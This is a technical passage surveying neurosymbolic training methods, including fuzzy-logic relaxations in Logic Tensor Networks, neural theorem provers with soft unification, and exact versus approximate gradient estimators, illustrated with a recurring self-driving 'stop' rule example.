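1. The network scores a batch of images. One image gets 0.4 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "stop", and another gets 0.9 and 0.8.
2. The program evaluates the rule on each image. Badreddine and colleagues use the product formula 1 − a + ac, which gives 0.64 and 0.82.
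3. It combines these values into one value for "every image". The formula is 1 − (mean of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p), where aᵢ is the value for image i. With p = 2, the result is about 0.715.
4. It combines the values of all the rules in a similar way. The loss is 1 minus this overall satisfaction, here 0.285 if there is only one rule.
5. Back-propagation computes the gradient of the loss, and the program adjusts the weights.

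Ordinary training labels fit the same scheme, because a label is a fact such as "image 12 shows a pedestrian". The exponent p controls how strictly "every" applies. With p = 1 the formula is a plain average, and as p grows it approaches the minimum, so the worst image increasingly determines the result.

Satisfaction and accuracy measure different things. If a classifier gives every positive example 0.6 and every negative example 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 classifies them all correctly, but satisfaction is only 0.6.

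How a rule is written also affects its score. In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, a condition holds for two of three objects, and the property that should follow has values of 0.7 and 0.8 for those two and 0.2 for the third. If the rule is written as an implication and averaged over all three objects, it scores 0.833, because the object that fails the condition counts as 1. If it is restricted to the two objects that meet the condition, it scores 0.75. The gap grows as more objects fail the condition. With 98 images that certainly show no pedestrian and two that do, scored 0.7 and 0.8 for "stop", the implication would average 0.995. LTN therefore lets programmers use an ordinary true-or-false test to restrict a rule to the relevant objects, and the excluded objects receive no gradient.

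For Badreddine and colleagues, a conclusion follows from the rules if every parameter setting that satisfies the rules to at least some degree q, chosen between 0.5 and 1, also gives the conclusion a value of at least q. Nobody can check every setting, so they use gradient descent to search for a counterexample. Finding one shows that the conclusion does not follow. If the search finds none, they assume that the conclusion follows, but gradient descent can miss counterexamples, so this guarantee is much weaker than the soundness of a discrete derivation.

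### Gradients that vanish or reach only one input

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) examines how a large collection of fuzzy operators behaves under gradient descent. It concludes that many, including some of the most popular, are "highly unsuitable" for learning.

When a conjunction is computed as a product, its derivative with respect to one input is the product of the others. With three conditions at 0.1, each derivative is only 0.01, so the gradient is smallest where the conjunction is furthest from true. With twenty conditions at 0.5, each derivative is about two millionths. Taking the logarithm solves this, because the derivative for each input x becomes 1/x and no longer depends on the others. But this only works for the outermost operation, such as "for every image", since a logarithm is not a degree of truth that another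 formula could use.

The Łukasiewicz "and" is flat whenever it returns 0, which happens for half of all possible combinations of two inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that for n inputs the gradient is nonzero on only 1/n! of the possible combinations, which is one in six for three inputs and fewer than one in three million for ten. In R3, one of the driving rules, a pedestrian at 0.4 and an emergency at 0.2 add up to less than 1, so a small change in either has no effect on R3.

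The Gödel operators almost always have a nonzero gradient, but only for one input. For "stop" under the three driving rules, raising the red-light value raises the Gödel result by the same amount, while small changes to the pedestrian or emergency value don't affect it. In product logic, all three concepts receive a gradient: 0.50 for the red light, 0.38 for the pedestrian and −0.48 for the emergency.

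A gradient that reaches only one input can also keep training from reaching a solution. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example "a or b, and not-a or c", with starting values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for a, b and c. Gradient ascent first raises a, because "a or b" has the lower truth value. Once a passes 0.5, "not-a or c" has the lower value, and the gradient pushes a back down. Training stays stuck with a near 0.5, although setting a and c to 1 would make the formula fully true. From random starting values, Gödel logic reached a full solution 88.8% of the time.

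LTN keeps the product formulas but shifts their inputs slightly away from the values where gradients vanish or explode. This breaks another logical law, that joining a statement to a certain truth with "and" leaves its score unchanged. With a shift of 0.01, "pedestrian and something certainly true" would score 0.406 instead of 0.4, so the stabilized "and" is no longer a t-norm.

### When training denies the pedestrian

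An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Training can therefore repair a violated rule by raising the conclusion's value or lowering the premise's. The formula used for the implication determines how strongly training adjusts each. For "pedestrian implies stop", with "pedestrian" at 0.4 and "stop" at 0.1, the five formulas in the table above behave as follows.

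| Implication | Value | Gradient on "pedestrian" | Gradient on "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach (product, "not a, or c") | 0.64 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Goguen (product, from the t-norm) | 0.25 | −0.625 | 2.5 |
| Kleene-Dienes (Gödel, "not a, or c") | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Gödel (from the t-norm) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | −1 | 1 |

With the Reichenbach formula, which LTN uses, the gradient that lowers the value of "pedestrian" is more than twice as large as the one that raises the value of "stop". If gradient ascent moved the two values directly in small steps, "pedestrian" would reach 0 when "stop" had risen only to 0.19. The rule would then be fully satisfied, even though the car would drive on. The imbalance grows when the values are sigmoid outputs. The sigmoid's slope is 0.24 where its output is 0.4 and 0.09 where its output is 0.1, so the gradients on the underlying scores are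 −0.216 for "pedestrian" and 0.036 for "stop", a ratio of six to one.

Van Krieken and colleagues defend lowering the premise's degree of truth as a reasonable default. Their example is the rule that all ravens are black. If a network reports a raven that isn't black, it has more likely misidentified some other object than misjudged the color of a raven, because most things are not ravens. The same argument applies to pedestrians if most images show none. But the argument is based only on how often the premise is true, not on how harmful a mistake would be, and a safety rule exists for the rare cases in which its premise is true.

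Formulas that never lower the premise have the opposite fault. If "pedestrian" is 0.1 and "stop" is 0, the Gödel implication still pushes "stop" upward as strongly as if "pedestrian" were 1, and the Goguen implication pushes it ten times as strongly. A car trained this way would learn to stop on nearly empty roads.

### Comparing operators on handwritten digits

To measure these effects, van Krieken and colleagues trained an MNIST digit classifier with labels for only 1% of the images, using rules as the training signal for the rest. One set of rules defined when two images show the same digit, for example "if x is a zero and y shows the same digit as x, then y is a zero". Another set covered pairs of digits that add up to nine. Without any rules, the classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, with a reported spread of 0.2 points.

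When the researchers used one system throughout for the same-digit rules, with implications of the form "not a, or c", product logic reached 96.5%, Gödel logic 95.3% and Łukasiewicz logic 94.9%. Only product logic clearly improved on training without rules. It placed 92% of its gradient on premises and 8% on conclusions. About 99% of the updates to premises were in the right direction, but the researchers estimate that random updates would do about as well, since most statements about which digit an image shows are false. Updates to conclusions were in the right direction 72% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

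The gradient on a rule's premises still matters. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications give conclusions the same gradient, but the Gödel implication gives premises none. In otherwise identical systems, accuracy was 96.0% with the Łukasiewicz implication and 90.5% with the Gödel implication. The Gödel result was well below the accuracy without rules, and only about 5% of the Gödel implication's gradient updates were correct.

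The researchers then combined operators from different systems. They used the logarithm of the product for "every", a generalized mean for "some", and a modified Reichenbach implication that has smaller gradients where the rule already holds. For "and" and "or", they chose the Yager operators, whose adjustable exponent gives the Łukasiewicz operators at one end of its range and approaches the Gödel operators at the other. On the sum-to-nine task, they also tried other versions of "and" and "or" in this mixture.

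| | Accuracy when used throughout | Accuracy when used only for "and" and "or" in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.1% | 20.3% |
| Gödel | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.2% | 97.0% |

When Łukasiewicz logic was used throughout, its gradient was zero for the whole run, so the network learned nothing from the rules. The ranking reversed in the mixture, where the Łukasiewicz "and" and "or" were among the best and the product versions made the classifier far worse than using no rules. How well an operator works for learning therefore depends on the operators it is combined with.

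A mixture trained on both sets of rules with plain gradient descent gave the best result, 98.0%. Mixtures like this do not preserve some of the usual logical laws. For example, "pedestrian implies stop" and "no pedestrian, or stop" are equivalent in classical logic. With the modified implication and the Yager "or" (exponent 1.5), their values are 0.79 and 0.63 when "pedestrian" is 0.4 and "stop" is 0.1.

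Van Krieken and colleagues recommend staying within one system for those who want logically equivalent formulas to have equal values. This works for some equivalences, such as "a implies c" and "not-c implies not-a" under the Reichenbach formula, but not for all. For example, the two versions of the driving rules get different values under product logic. The experiments also use a small, easy dataset, and the paper cites a method without rules that reaches 98.9% with 100 labeled images. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how operators differ than about how much rules can add.

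### Rules over time and fuzzy units in language models

Many rules concern order. For example, a pedestrian who is on the street in one video frame will usually still be there in the next. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends LTN so that rules can refer directly to time steps, positions in a sequence or nodes in a graph. Its example uses videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears, and one rule is that if the digit is complete in one frame, it is complete in the next.

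The program applies this rule only to pairs of consecutive frames, using the same kind of true-or-false restriction as LTN. A video of 100 frames has 99 such pairs out of 10,000 pairs in total, so irrelevant pairs neither inflate the score nor use computation. The framework keeps LTN's fuzzy formulas, and without such structure it reduces to the original LTN. The gradient problems therefore remain, but in a new form. Each frame between the first and last is the conclusion of one implication and the premise of another, so the two implications can push its value in opposite directions.

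*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) puts fuzzy operators inside a language model. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers gather information from other words, and feed-forward layers process the result for each word. Oskin replaced part of the feed-forward layer with units that compute either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"), where A and B are learned values between 0 and 1.

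The 125-million-parameter model predicted text as well as a standard model of the same size but was slightly worse at grammar. Outside the layer closest to the input, training also weakened the logical form of most two-part conditions, turning them into something closer to scaling one value by the other. When Oskin built the whole layer from logical units, training broke down within about 16,000 steps. Oskin attributes this to the gradients of products whose inputs are close to 0 or 1.

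Adding units that track whether a feature occurred earlier in the text recovered much of the lost grammar. Some of these units have a readable function, such as those that respond to a comparative like "larger" and help predict "than", but they make up only a few percent of the network. The others also combine two inputs with an explicit "and" or "but not", but nobody chose what those inputs stand for, so knowing how a unit combines them doesn't explain what it detects.

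### Matching names by similarity

The relaxations so far soften the logical operations but still require names to match exactly, so a rule about "grandfather" never applies to a fact about "grandpa". Neural theorem provers let names match approximately. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) introduced them in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* to fill gaps in databases of facts.

Their prover works backward from a query. To prove that Abe is Bart's grandpa, it looks for a fact or rule whose conclusion matches the query, then tries to prove the rule's conditions in the same way. An ordinary prover matches only identical names. The neural prover gives each name a learned vector and scores a match by e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the two vectors. Identical names score 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the distance grows.

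Suppose that the database contains the facts that Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent, along with the rule that a parent's father is a grandfather. If "grandpa" and "grandfather" are 0.1 apart, the proof runs as follows:

1. The query matches the conclusion of the rule with a score of e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.90.
2. The condition "Abe is the father of someone" matches the fact about Homer with a score of 1.
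3. The condition "Homer is a parent of Bart" matches the other fact with a score of 1.
4. The score of the proof is its weakest match, 0.90.

The prover compares all possible proofs up to a fixed depth and returns the highest score. It joins the steps within each proof using the Gödel "and", then joins the alternative proofs using the Gödel "or". During training, it hides a known fact, tries to prove it from the rest, and adjusts the vectors to raise that fact's score and lower the scores of randomly altered facts.

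Because e⁻ᵈ is never exactly 0, almost any two names can match to some degree. A match fails only if the two statements have different numbers of arguments. Training brings names together if they play similar roles in the data, even if they mean different things. Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of the sisters Lisa and Maggie, whose vectors might be close because they have the same parents and live in the same city. This helps when the prover has to guess where Maggie lives. But a fact about Lisa's age would also support the same claim about Maggie, with an equally high score. If a traffic system placed "brake light" at a distance of 0.5 from "red light", a rule to stop at red lights would apply to brake lights with a score of 0.61.

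The proof trace is still readable, since it lists every fact, rule and match. A reader can object to a step that treats Lisa as Maggie, which isn't possible with most networks. However, the derivation is no longer sound.

The same caution applies to rules that the prover learns. It starts from a template such as "r holds between X and Y if s holds between X and Z and t between Z and Y", learns vectors for r, s and t, and prints the known name closest to each vector. In a geography test, one printed rule was that a country is in the same region as its neighbor's neighbor. Its confidence was 0.32, so at least one learned vector was quite far from its printed name.

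In that test, the prover had to find the regions of countries from facts about neighbors and locations. The researchers compared it with ComplEx, a model that scores possible facts directly from vectors, without rules. On the easiest version, the prover scored 90.8 and ComplEx 99.4 out of 100. On the hardest, which required chaining through several countries, the prover scored 56.7 and ComplEx 48.4, but the prover's results varied by about 18 points between runs. Training the prover and ComplEx together on shared vectors worked better, outperforming ComplEx on three of the four databases.

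Soft matching also removes the main way ordinary provers save time, which is abandoning a proof at the first mismatch. A neural prover has to continue. The geography database has 1,158 facts, so a rule with two conditions can match about 1.3 million pairs of facts, most of them with tiny scores. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that these additional proof paths can become a computational problem in larger programs. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) describes the original design as enumerating every possible proof path and keeping only the best.

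### Repairs to soft matching

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, show that a neural theorem prover can give different scores to programs with the same meaning. In logic, "unification" means matching two expressions. Suppose white matches grey with a score of 0.5, grey matches black with 0.5, and white matches black with 0.25. One program contains the general rule that every color equals itself. Another states separately that white equals white, grey equals grey, and black equals black.

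The prover returns 0.25 for the query "white equals black" with the general rule. With the list, it can also use "grey equals grey" by matching white to the first grey and black to the second. The weakest match in that proof is 0.5, so the indirect proof through grey scores twice as high as the direct comparison.

Maene and De Raedt's system, DeepSoftLog, treats matches as probabilistic facts and multiplies their probabilities. The detour then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, no more than the direct match. They prove that a detour never scores higher than the direct match if each match scores e⁻ᵈ and d is a true distance, because a path through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. DeepSoftLog also lets programmers decide which names may match approximately, so a traffic system could require an exact match for "red light".

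Multiplication also helps training. In the original prover, each query adjusts only the weakest match in the best proof. If a wrong proof starts with the highest score, training strengthens it and may never find the right one. With probabilities, every proof can receive a gradient, but the counting problem from exact inference returns, so DeepSoftLog needs knowledge compilation. The original prover doesn't, because minimum and maximum give the right result even when proofs share facts. For large programs, DeepSoftLog uses only the best few proofs, so some proofs again receive no gradient.

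Similarity still violates the transitive law, as Maene and Tsamoura (2025) point out in *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs*. If "white is grey" and "grey is black" are separate random facts, both can be true while "white is black" is false. Three colors allow eight combinations of such facts, three of which are inconsistent in this way. Their method assigns probabilities only to the five consistent combinations. They report results up to 42% higher than those of earlier provers, including DeepSoftLog.

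Matches can still be wrong after these repairs make the scores consistent. If the learned vectors for Lisa and Maggie are close, the calculation will still transfer facts from one to the other. Training also remains difficult. *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (Cui, Chionh and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse gradients among the main difficulties of neural theorem provers and proposes combining these provers with models that score facts directly.

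### The case for relaxation

The strongest reason to accept these defects is computational. A fuzzy formula needs one small calculation for each "and", "or" and "not", so the work grows in proportion to the formula's length. Even for 9×9 Sudoku, which exact compilers cannot handle, a relaxation can score every encoded constraint one after another in a single pass. The result supplies a gradient, though it is not the probability that the board is valid. The formula's length is measured after the program has written out every case. A rule about pairs of images has 4,096 cases in a batch of 64, and in the digit experiments the rules lengthened training from about 35 minutes to nearly two hours.

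Relaxed rules also tolerate exceptions. If a rule holds perfectly in 99 images and fails completely in one, strict logic counts "the rule holds in every image" as false. The LTN formula gives it a score of 0.99 with p = 1 and 0.9 with p = 2. This tolerance suits rules that are only usually true and data with some wrong labels. It is a weakness for a rule that must never fail, such as one requiring a car not to hit anyone, because a score of 0.99 can hide a single violation.

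Relaxed rules can also correct a network on unlabeled data. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a picture in which a network assigns a score of 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it. It assigns 0.5 to the part being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. The rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. In product logic, the derivative of the rule's truth value is 0.77 with respect to the "cushion" score, 0.43 with respect to "armrest" and -0.43 with respect to "chair". Training on the rule therefore mainly raises the score for "cushion", the more plausible label, but the same update lowers the score for "chair", even if the first object is a chair.

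## Training when the exact calculation is too expensive

When the circuit for a formula is too large to build, a training program can still estimate the count or its gradient. Gradient descent tolerates some error because each update is small and later examples can correct it. Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while errors that always point the same way add up. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the exact gradient, and biased otherwise.

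The driving example is small enough to check each substitute against the exact answer. With probabilities of 0.7 for a red light, 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for an emergency, "stop" has a probability of 0.736. Its exact derivatives with respect to those three probabilities are 0.48, 0.44 and −0.42.

### Keeping only the most probable proofs

Each driving rule gives one proof of "stop". The proof through R1 has a probability of 0.56, the one through R2 0.32, and the one through R3 0.08. A top-k method finds the k most probable proofs, makes an exact count of the cases they cover, and ignores the other proofs. Scallop, a neuro-symbolic programming system, works this way.

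With k = 1, only R1 remains. The estimate falls to 0.56, and the derivatives become 0.8 for the red light, 0 for the pedestrian and −0.7 for the emergency. The estimate is never too high, because the method only leaves cases out. The gradient, however, is biased toward the network's current predictions. Suppose an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The exact gradient would raise the predicted probabilities of both a red light and a pedestrian. The top-1 gradient raises only the red light's, which widens R1's lead, so the next pass selects R1 again. Verreet, De Smet and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN*, warn that such methods can reinforce a network's incorrect predictions.

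A larger k helps, but k limits the amount of computation, not the error. With k = 2, the method drops R3, the only rule that makes the car stop during an emergency, and the emergency's derivative becomes −0.82, almost twice its exact value. In tests by Valentin and colleagues on adding two-digit numbers, the top-k version of Scallop averaged 82.6% accuracy, while exact inference averaged 91.0%. The top-k results also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 2 for exact inference.

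### Sampling assignments

Plain sampling draws a value for each concept according to the network's probabilities, runs the rules on the result, and repeats. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from these draws. For the red light, a draw that leads to "stop" contributes 1/0.7 (about 1.43) if the light is red and −1/0.3 (about −3.33) if it isn't. A draw that leads to "go" contributes nothing. Draws that lead to "stop" with a red light make up 61.6% of the total, and those that lead to "stop" without one make up 12%, so the average contribution is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, which is the exact derivative.

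The estimator is therefore unbiased, although no single draw is close to 0.48. A variant, IndeCateR, reduces the variance by sampling once with the concept fixed as true and once with it fixed as false, then subtracting the two success rates.

Neither version helps when successful draws are rare. Maene and colleagues point out that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the formula's probability. If a network still gives every digit equal probability in every cell of a 9×9 Sudoku board, only about one in 3 × 10⁵⁵ draws is a valid board. Practically every draw then contributes zero, so sampling leaves the network unchanged rather than training it in a wrong direction.

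Sampling gets easier as the network grows more confident. Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition with exact gradients and computed sampled gradients for comparison. The sampled gradients were useless at first and became faithful after about 700 training steps. A network trained only on sampled gradients would have no usable signal during those steps. The problem is worse for large formulas. Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of concepts the network can get wrong while sampling still works does not grow with the size of the formula.

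On small problems, the choice between approximate and exact training makes little difference. Valentin and colleagues trained a system to identify plant species from the margin, shape and texture of a leaf. These features have at most 120 combinations. Training with REINFORCE reached 79.6% accuracy, and training with exact inference reached 80.8%.

### Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax gradients

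Other estimators are designed to get a gradient from every sample, including unsuccessful ones, by evaluating the rules with relaxed formulas, which are differentiable.

The straight-through estimator draws 0 or 1 for each concept, takes the slopes of the relaxed formula at that point, and applies them to the probabilities as though the probabilities had gone into the formula. Relaxed formulas agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, but their slopes there can be wrong. Suppose a draw contains a pedestrian and nothing else. The car has to stop whether or not there is an emergency, so the slope for the emergency should be 0. In product logic, however, the three driving rules give "stop" a value of 1 − e(1 − e), where e is the emergency value. At e = 0 the slope is −1, so training would lower the emergency probability for no reason.

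Across all draws in this example, such errors mostly cancel, and the average derivative is −0.436 instead of −0.42. If the engineer merges R2 and R3 into one rule, the bias disappears, so the direction of the bias depends on how the engineer happened to write the rules.

Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the network's scores and converts them into values between 0 and 1 instead of a hard choice. Lowering a setting called the temperature pushes these values towards 0 or 1, so they look more like real draws, but it makes the gradients erratic. Higher temperatures give steadier gradients, but the formula is then evaluated at in-between values, where relaxed logic and probability give different results. This estimator is also biased, and the direction of the bias again depends on how the formula is written.

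### A network that imitates the counter

A-NeSI replaces the exact count with a second neural network. To train this network, A-NeSI generates random probabilities for the concepts, samples concepts from them, and applies the rules to obtain the output. The network learns to predict that output from the probabilities. Once it predicts well enough, ordinary back-propagation through it can train the concept extractor.

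A neural network trained to imitate the rules gives a biased gradient, and the bias has no fixed direction. The gradient is wrong wherever the imitation is wrong, and the method does not bound the error. Verreet and colleagues add that reducing the bias takes extensive optimization and tuning. However, the network runs quickly and needs only examples of the rules' inputs and outputs, so the rules can be any program.

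Valentin and colleagues trained A-NeSI briefly on four-digit addition, and its best variant reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for exact search. They attribute the gap to the short training, since A-NeSI's developers report 92.6% after training for much longer. With eight digits, exact search ran out of time, while A-NeSI reached about 70% with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds of reasoning per example.

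### Treating parts of a formula as independent

Product logic can also approximate the exact count, but it treats a formula's conditions as independent even when they share concepts. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. A 4×4 Sudoku board has 56 pairs of cells that must differ, and two digits chosen at random from four differ with probability 3/4. Treating the 56 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 4¹⁶ × (3/4)⁵⁶, or about 433 valid boards, when the true number is 288. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* repeats the calculation for an encoding of the same boards that uses true-or-false variables and has 336 conditions. The estimate is then about 7 × 10⁻²².

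Semantic strengthening is a compromise that measures which conditions depend on each other most, compiles those together exactly, and treats only the resulting groups as independent.

### Measuring the gradients

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The deterministic substitutes do fairly well in the driving example.

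| Gradient of "stop" | Red light | Pedestrian | Emergency | Cosine similarity with exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 1 |
| Most probable proof only | 0.80 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.82 |
| Two most probable proofs | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.82 | 0.90 |
| Product logic, three rules | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.48 | 0.99 |
| Gödel logic, three rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

Derivatives are harder to approximate for large formulas. Approximating a derivative to within a given relative error remains NP-hard even if the method may exceed that error with some small probability. Maene and colleagues use relative error because a small absolute error would be too easy to achieve. If the true derivative is a billionth, an estimator that always returns zero has a tiny absolute error, but the network learns nothing from it.

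Their own estimator, WeightME, draws only from assignments that satisfy the formula, each in proportion to its probability. In the driving example, 83.7% of such draws contain a red light. Using the same contributions as before, the average is 0.837/0.7 − 0.163/0.3 = 0.65. This is the exact derivative of the logarithm of the count (0.48/0.736), and training usually optimizes that logarithm anyway. Every draw contributes to the estimate, and the number of draws needed doesn't grow with the formula, provided that the formula carries a minimum amount of information about the concept. The hard part is finding satisfying assignments, which requires repeated calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for them.

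To compare the methods, Maene and colleagues took formulas from an annual competition for model-counting programs and set the weights to random values around 0.5, as in an untrained network. They also used a simpler formula from ROAD-R, a dataset with logical requirements for object detection in self-driving cars. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each method's gradient and the exact gradient.

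| Method | Biased? | 2021 competition (120 instances) | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 draws | No | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Product logic | Yes | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gumbel-softmax, 10 draws | Yes | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Straight-through, 10 draws | Yes | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Gödel logic | Yes | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 draws | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Best 100 partial assignments | Yes | Timed out | 0.69 |

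Plain sampling comes last even though it is unbiased, because it usually found no satisfying assignment. An unbiased estimator is of little use if it needs an impractical number of samples. Product logic comes second despite being biased. WeightME comes first, but the version in the experiment used a fast sampler whose accuracy is unproven, although it passes statistical tests.

A single gradient at the start of training is a poor predictor of where training ends up, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They used the polynomial-time methods, whose running time stays manageable as formulas grow, to adjust the weights for up to 10,000 steps, aiming to make a formula as probable as possible. None of the methods succeeded consistently, even though the 33 instances were easier ones with fewer than 1,000 variables, which exact solvers handle comfortably. The researchers left out the methods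 that search for a satisfying assignment, because finding one already solves the task.

In the first experiment, none of these slower methods finished every instance within five minutes, and none fully matched the speed of d4, the exact compiler that provided the reference gradients. The comparison somewhat favors d4 because the researchers kept only instances that exact solvers could handle. Still, there is little reason to approximate a formula that an exact compiler can handle.

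### Three places to approximate

Many exact compilers work from the bottom up, building a small circuit for each condition and then multiplying the circuits together until one remains. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* identifies three places to approximate in this process. A program can simplify the circuit for each condition, compress the products as they grow, or stop multiplying early and treat the remaining circuits as independent.

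The paper's system, APRICOT, uses tensor trains for the first two. A condition can be written as a table with an entry for every assignment, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tensor train stores this table as a chain of small matrices, with one matrix for each value of each concept. To look up an entry, the program picks the matrices for the chosen values and multiplies them. Multiplying two tensor trains also multiplies their matrix sizes, so two trains of size 30 yield one of size 900. APRICOT then compresses the result, for example to a maximum size of 500, by discarding the parts that contribute least.

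This compression can come with an error bound. If the square root of the summed squared differences between the true table and the compressed one is at most ε, the final probability is off by at most ε, whatever the network predicts. This limits the absolute error, so a bound of 0.01 is informative for a probability of 0.5 but not for one of a billionth. Errors from simplifying separate conditions roughly add up when the circuits are multiplied exactly. The independence step has no comparable bound.

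In experiments on 6×6 Sudoku, the merging order and the maximum size strongly affected both speed and accuracy. Each configuration merged 216 conditions into five circuits and treated the five as independent. Merging the conditions that share the most cells first took 42 seconds and gave a board count off by a factor of about 20. Merging in random order took 95 seconds and gave a count off by a factor of about 2,600. With the first order, lowering the maximum size from 500 to 50 cut the time to 5 seconds but raised the error to a factor of about 90.

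### When the total is right and the circuit is wrong

On 9×9 Sudoku, some heavily compressed circuits gave good estimates of the total number of boards but could not distinguish valid boards from invalid ones in a test on 1,000 of each.

For example, five of the eight combinations of concepts in the driving rules mean "stop". Suppose a faulty circuit lets the car go when there is only a red light and makes it stop when there is nothing. It still counts five combinations, because one error removes a combination and the other adds one. But with the extractor's probabilities, it gives "stop" a probability of 0.544 instead of 0.736. Opposite errors can cancel in a count, where every combination has the same weight, but not when a network weights the combinations differently, as it does in training.

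The researchers therefore also tested circuits for other tasks with 64 random sets of weights. These tasks were addition and multiplication of handwritten numbers and two tasks with CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects. In CLEVR-Diff, the system decides whether all the objects in a scene are different, and in CLEVR-CountDiff it counts the different kinds. On multiplication and both CLEVR tasks, APRICOT handled larger problems than the exact compiler in the comparison, and its probabilities were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from the independence approximation.

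### Why a carried digit breaks the independence approximation

More accurate probabilities did not always lead to better learning. On Visual Sudoku and CLEVR-Diff, treating the conditions as independent worked about as well as the more careful methods, and every method recognized close to 99% of the concepts. The independence approximation did far worse on the arithmetic tasks and CLEVR-CountDiff, and nearly half of its training runs on arithmetic failed outright.

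The paper's explanation is that the second group of tasks uses intermediate values that no image shows, such as the carry in column addition. Suppose the images show 27 + 35 and the label is 62. Only two combinations are consistent with that label. Either the units add up to 12 and the tens to 5, with a carry of 1, or the units add up to 2 and the tens to 6, with no carry.

If the program treats the two columns as independent, they can use different carries, so it also accepts 12 in the units with 6 in the tens, which makes 72, and 2 with 5, which makes 52. Suppose the network gives the units a 0.9 probability of adding up to 12 and 0.1 of adding up to 2, and gives the tens 0.4 for 5 and 0.6 for 6. The exact probability of the label, 62, is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the gradient strongly favors 5 in the tens. Under the independence approximation, each column is valid with probability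 1, so the label also has probability 1 and training doesn't correct the tens.

Sudoku has no such hidden values. Its conditions compare digits that the network reads directly from the images, so a pair of equal digits in a row produces a correction regardless of the other digits. CLEVR-Diff compares pairs of objects in the same way, whereas CLEVR-CountDiff uses a running count that neighboring conditions must agree on. Both tasks use the same kind of images, so the contrast between them supports the explanation, although the paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis. The comparison on multiplication is less controlled because the independence method needed a different set of conditions to get any useful gradient.

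### Training around a discrete reasoner

Since only the network needs gradients, a system can leave the reasoner discrete and use its answers to construct a training signal.

Abductive learning trains the network by revising the concepts it predicts. Suppose the network reports only a red light, but the label is "go". A logic program looks for a revision of the concepts that agrees with the rules and the label. It could remove the red light or add an emergency. With the usual probabilities, removing the red light gives the more probable combination (0.144 against 0.084), so the network trains on "no red light" as if a person had supplied that label. If the image came from an ambulance crossing a red light, "no red light" is wrong. Committing to one revision has the same weakness as keeping one proof, because the choice depends on the network's current probabilities.

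EM-NeSy trains the network toward the probability of each concept given the label, so it keeps both explanations. For the same image, it would set targets of 0.32 for the red light and 0.45 for the emergency. On addition with four-digit numbers, Seibt and colleagues reached 92.5% by training toward these probabilities. When they used only the most probable assignment, the average fell to 33.4% and results varied greatly between runs.

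Avoiding differentiation also saves time and memory. For 100-digit numbers, Seibt and colleagues calculated the probabilities with belief propagation, which passes messages between connected variables and is exact when the connections form no loops. EM-NeSy cut training time from 36 to 8.5 minutes and peak memory from 91 to 36 gigabytes. Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes form many loops, and belief propagation failed on the 9×9 board. A replacement that samples boards and gives partial credit for each satisfied condition reached only 53.3%, barely above guessing. EM-NeSy can use any inference program, but if the program's answers are poor, so is the training signal.

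DPNL, the exact search over partial assignments, also treats the rules as a separate program. For each partial assignment, this program returns whether the output is certain, impossible or undecided. It can be ordinary code that runs until it needs a concept that has no value yet, then returns "undecided". The search computes its result by multiplying and adding the network's probabilities, so the result has exact gradients even though the rules have none.

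Some problems call for a best solution instead of a probability, such as the fastest route across a map. If a network predicts the travel time for each map cell and a solver returns the route, a small change in the predicted times usually leaves the route unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Black-box differentiation calls the solver a second time, with the times shifted in the direction that should reduce the loss. Suppose the network predicts a time of 10 for route A and 11 for route B, but B is correct. If the shift adds 2 to the time for A, the solver switches to B. The difference between the two answers provides the gradient, and training on it raises the predicted times along A and lowers them along B. If the shift added only 0.5, the solver would return A again and the gradient would still be zero.

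I-MLE adds random noise to the costs before calling the solver, and averages the differences over several calls. Marra and colleagues say both methods construct surrogate gradients. Maene and colleagues classify I-MLE as biased. This is unsurprising because it uses only the best solutions and ignores how probability is spread over the others.

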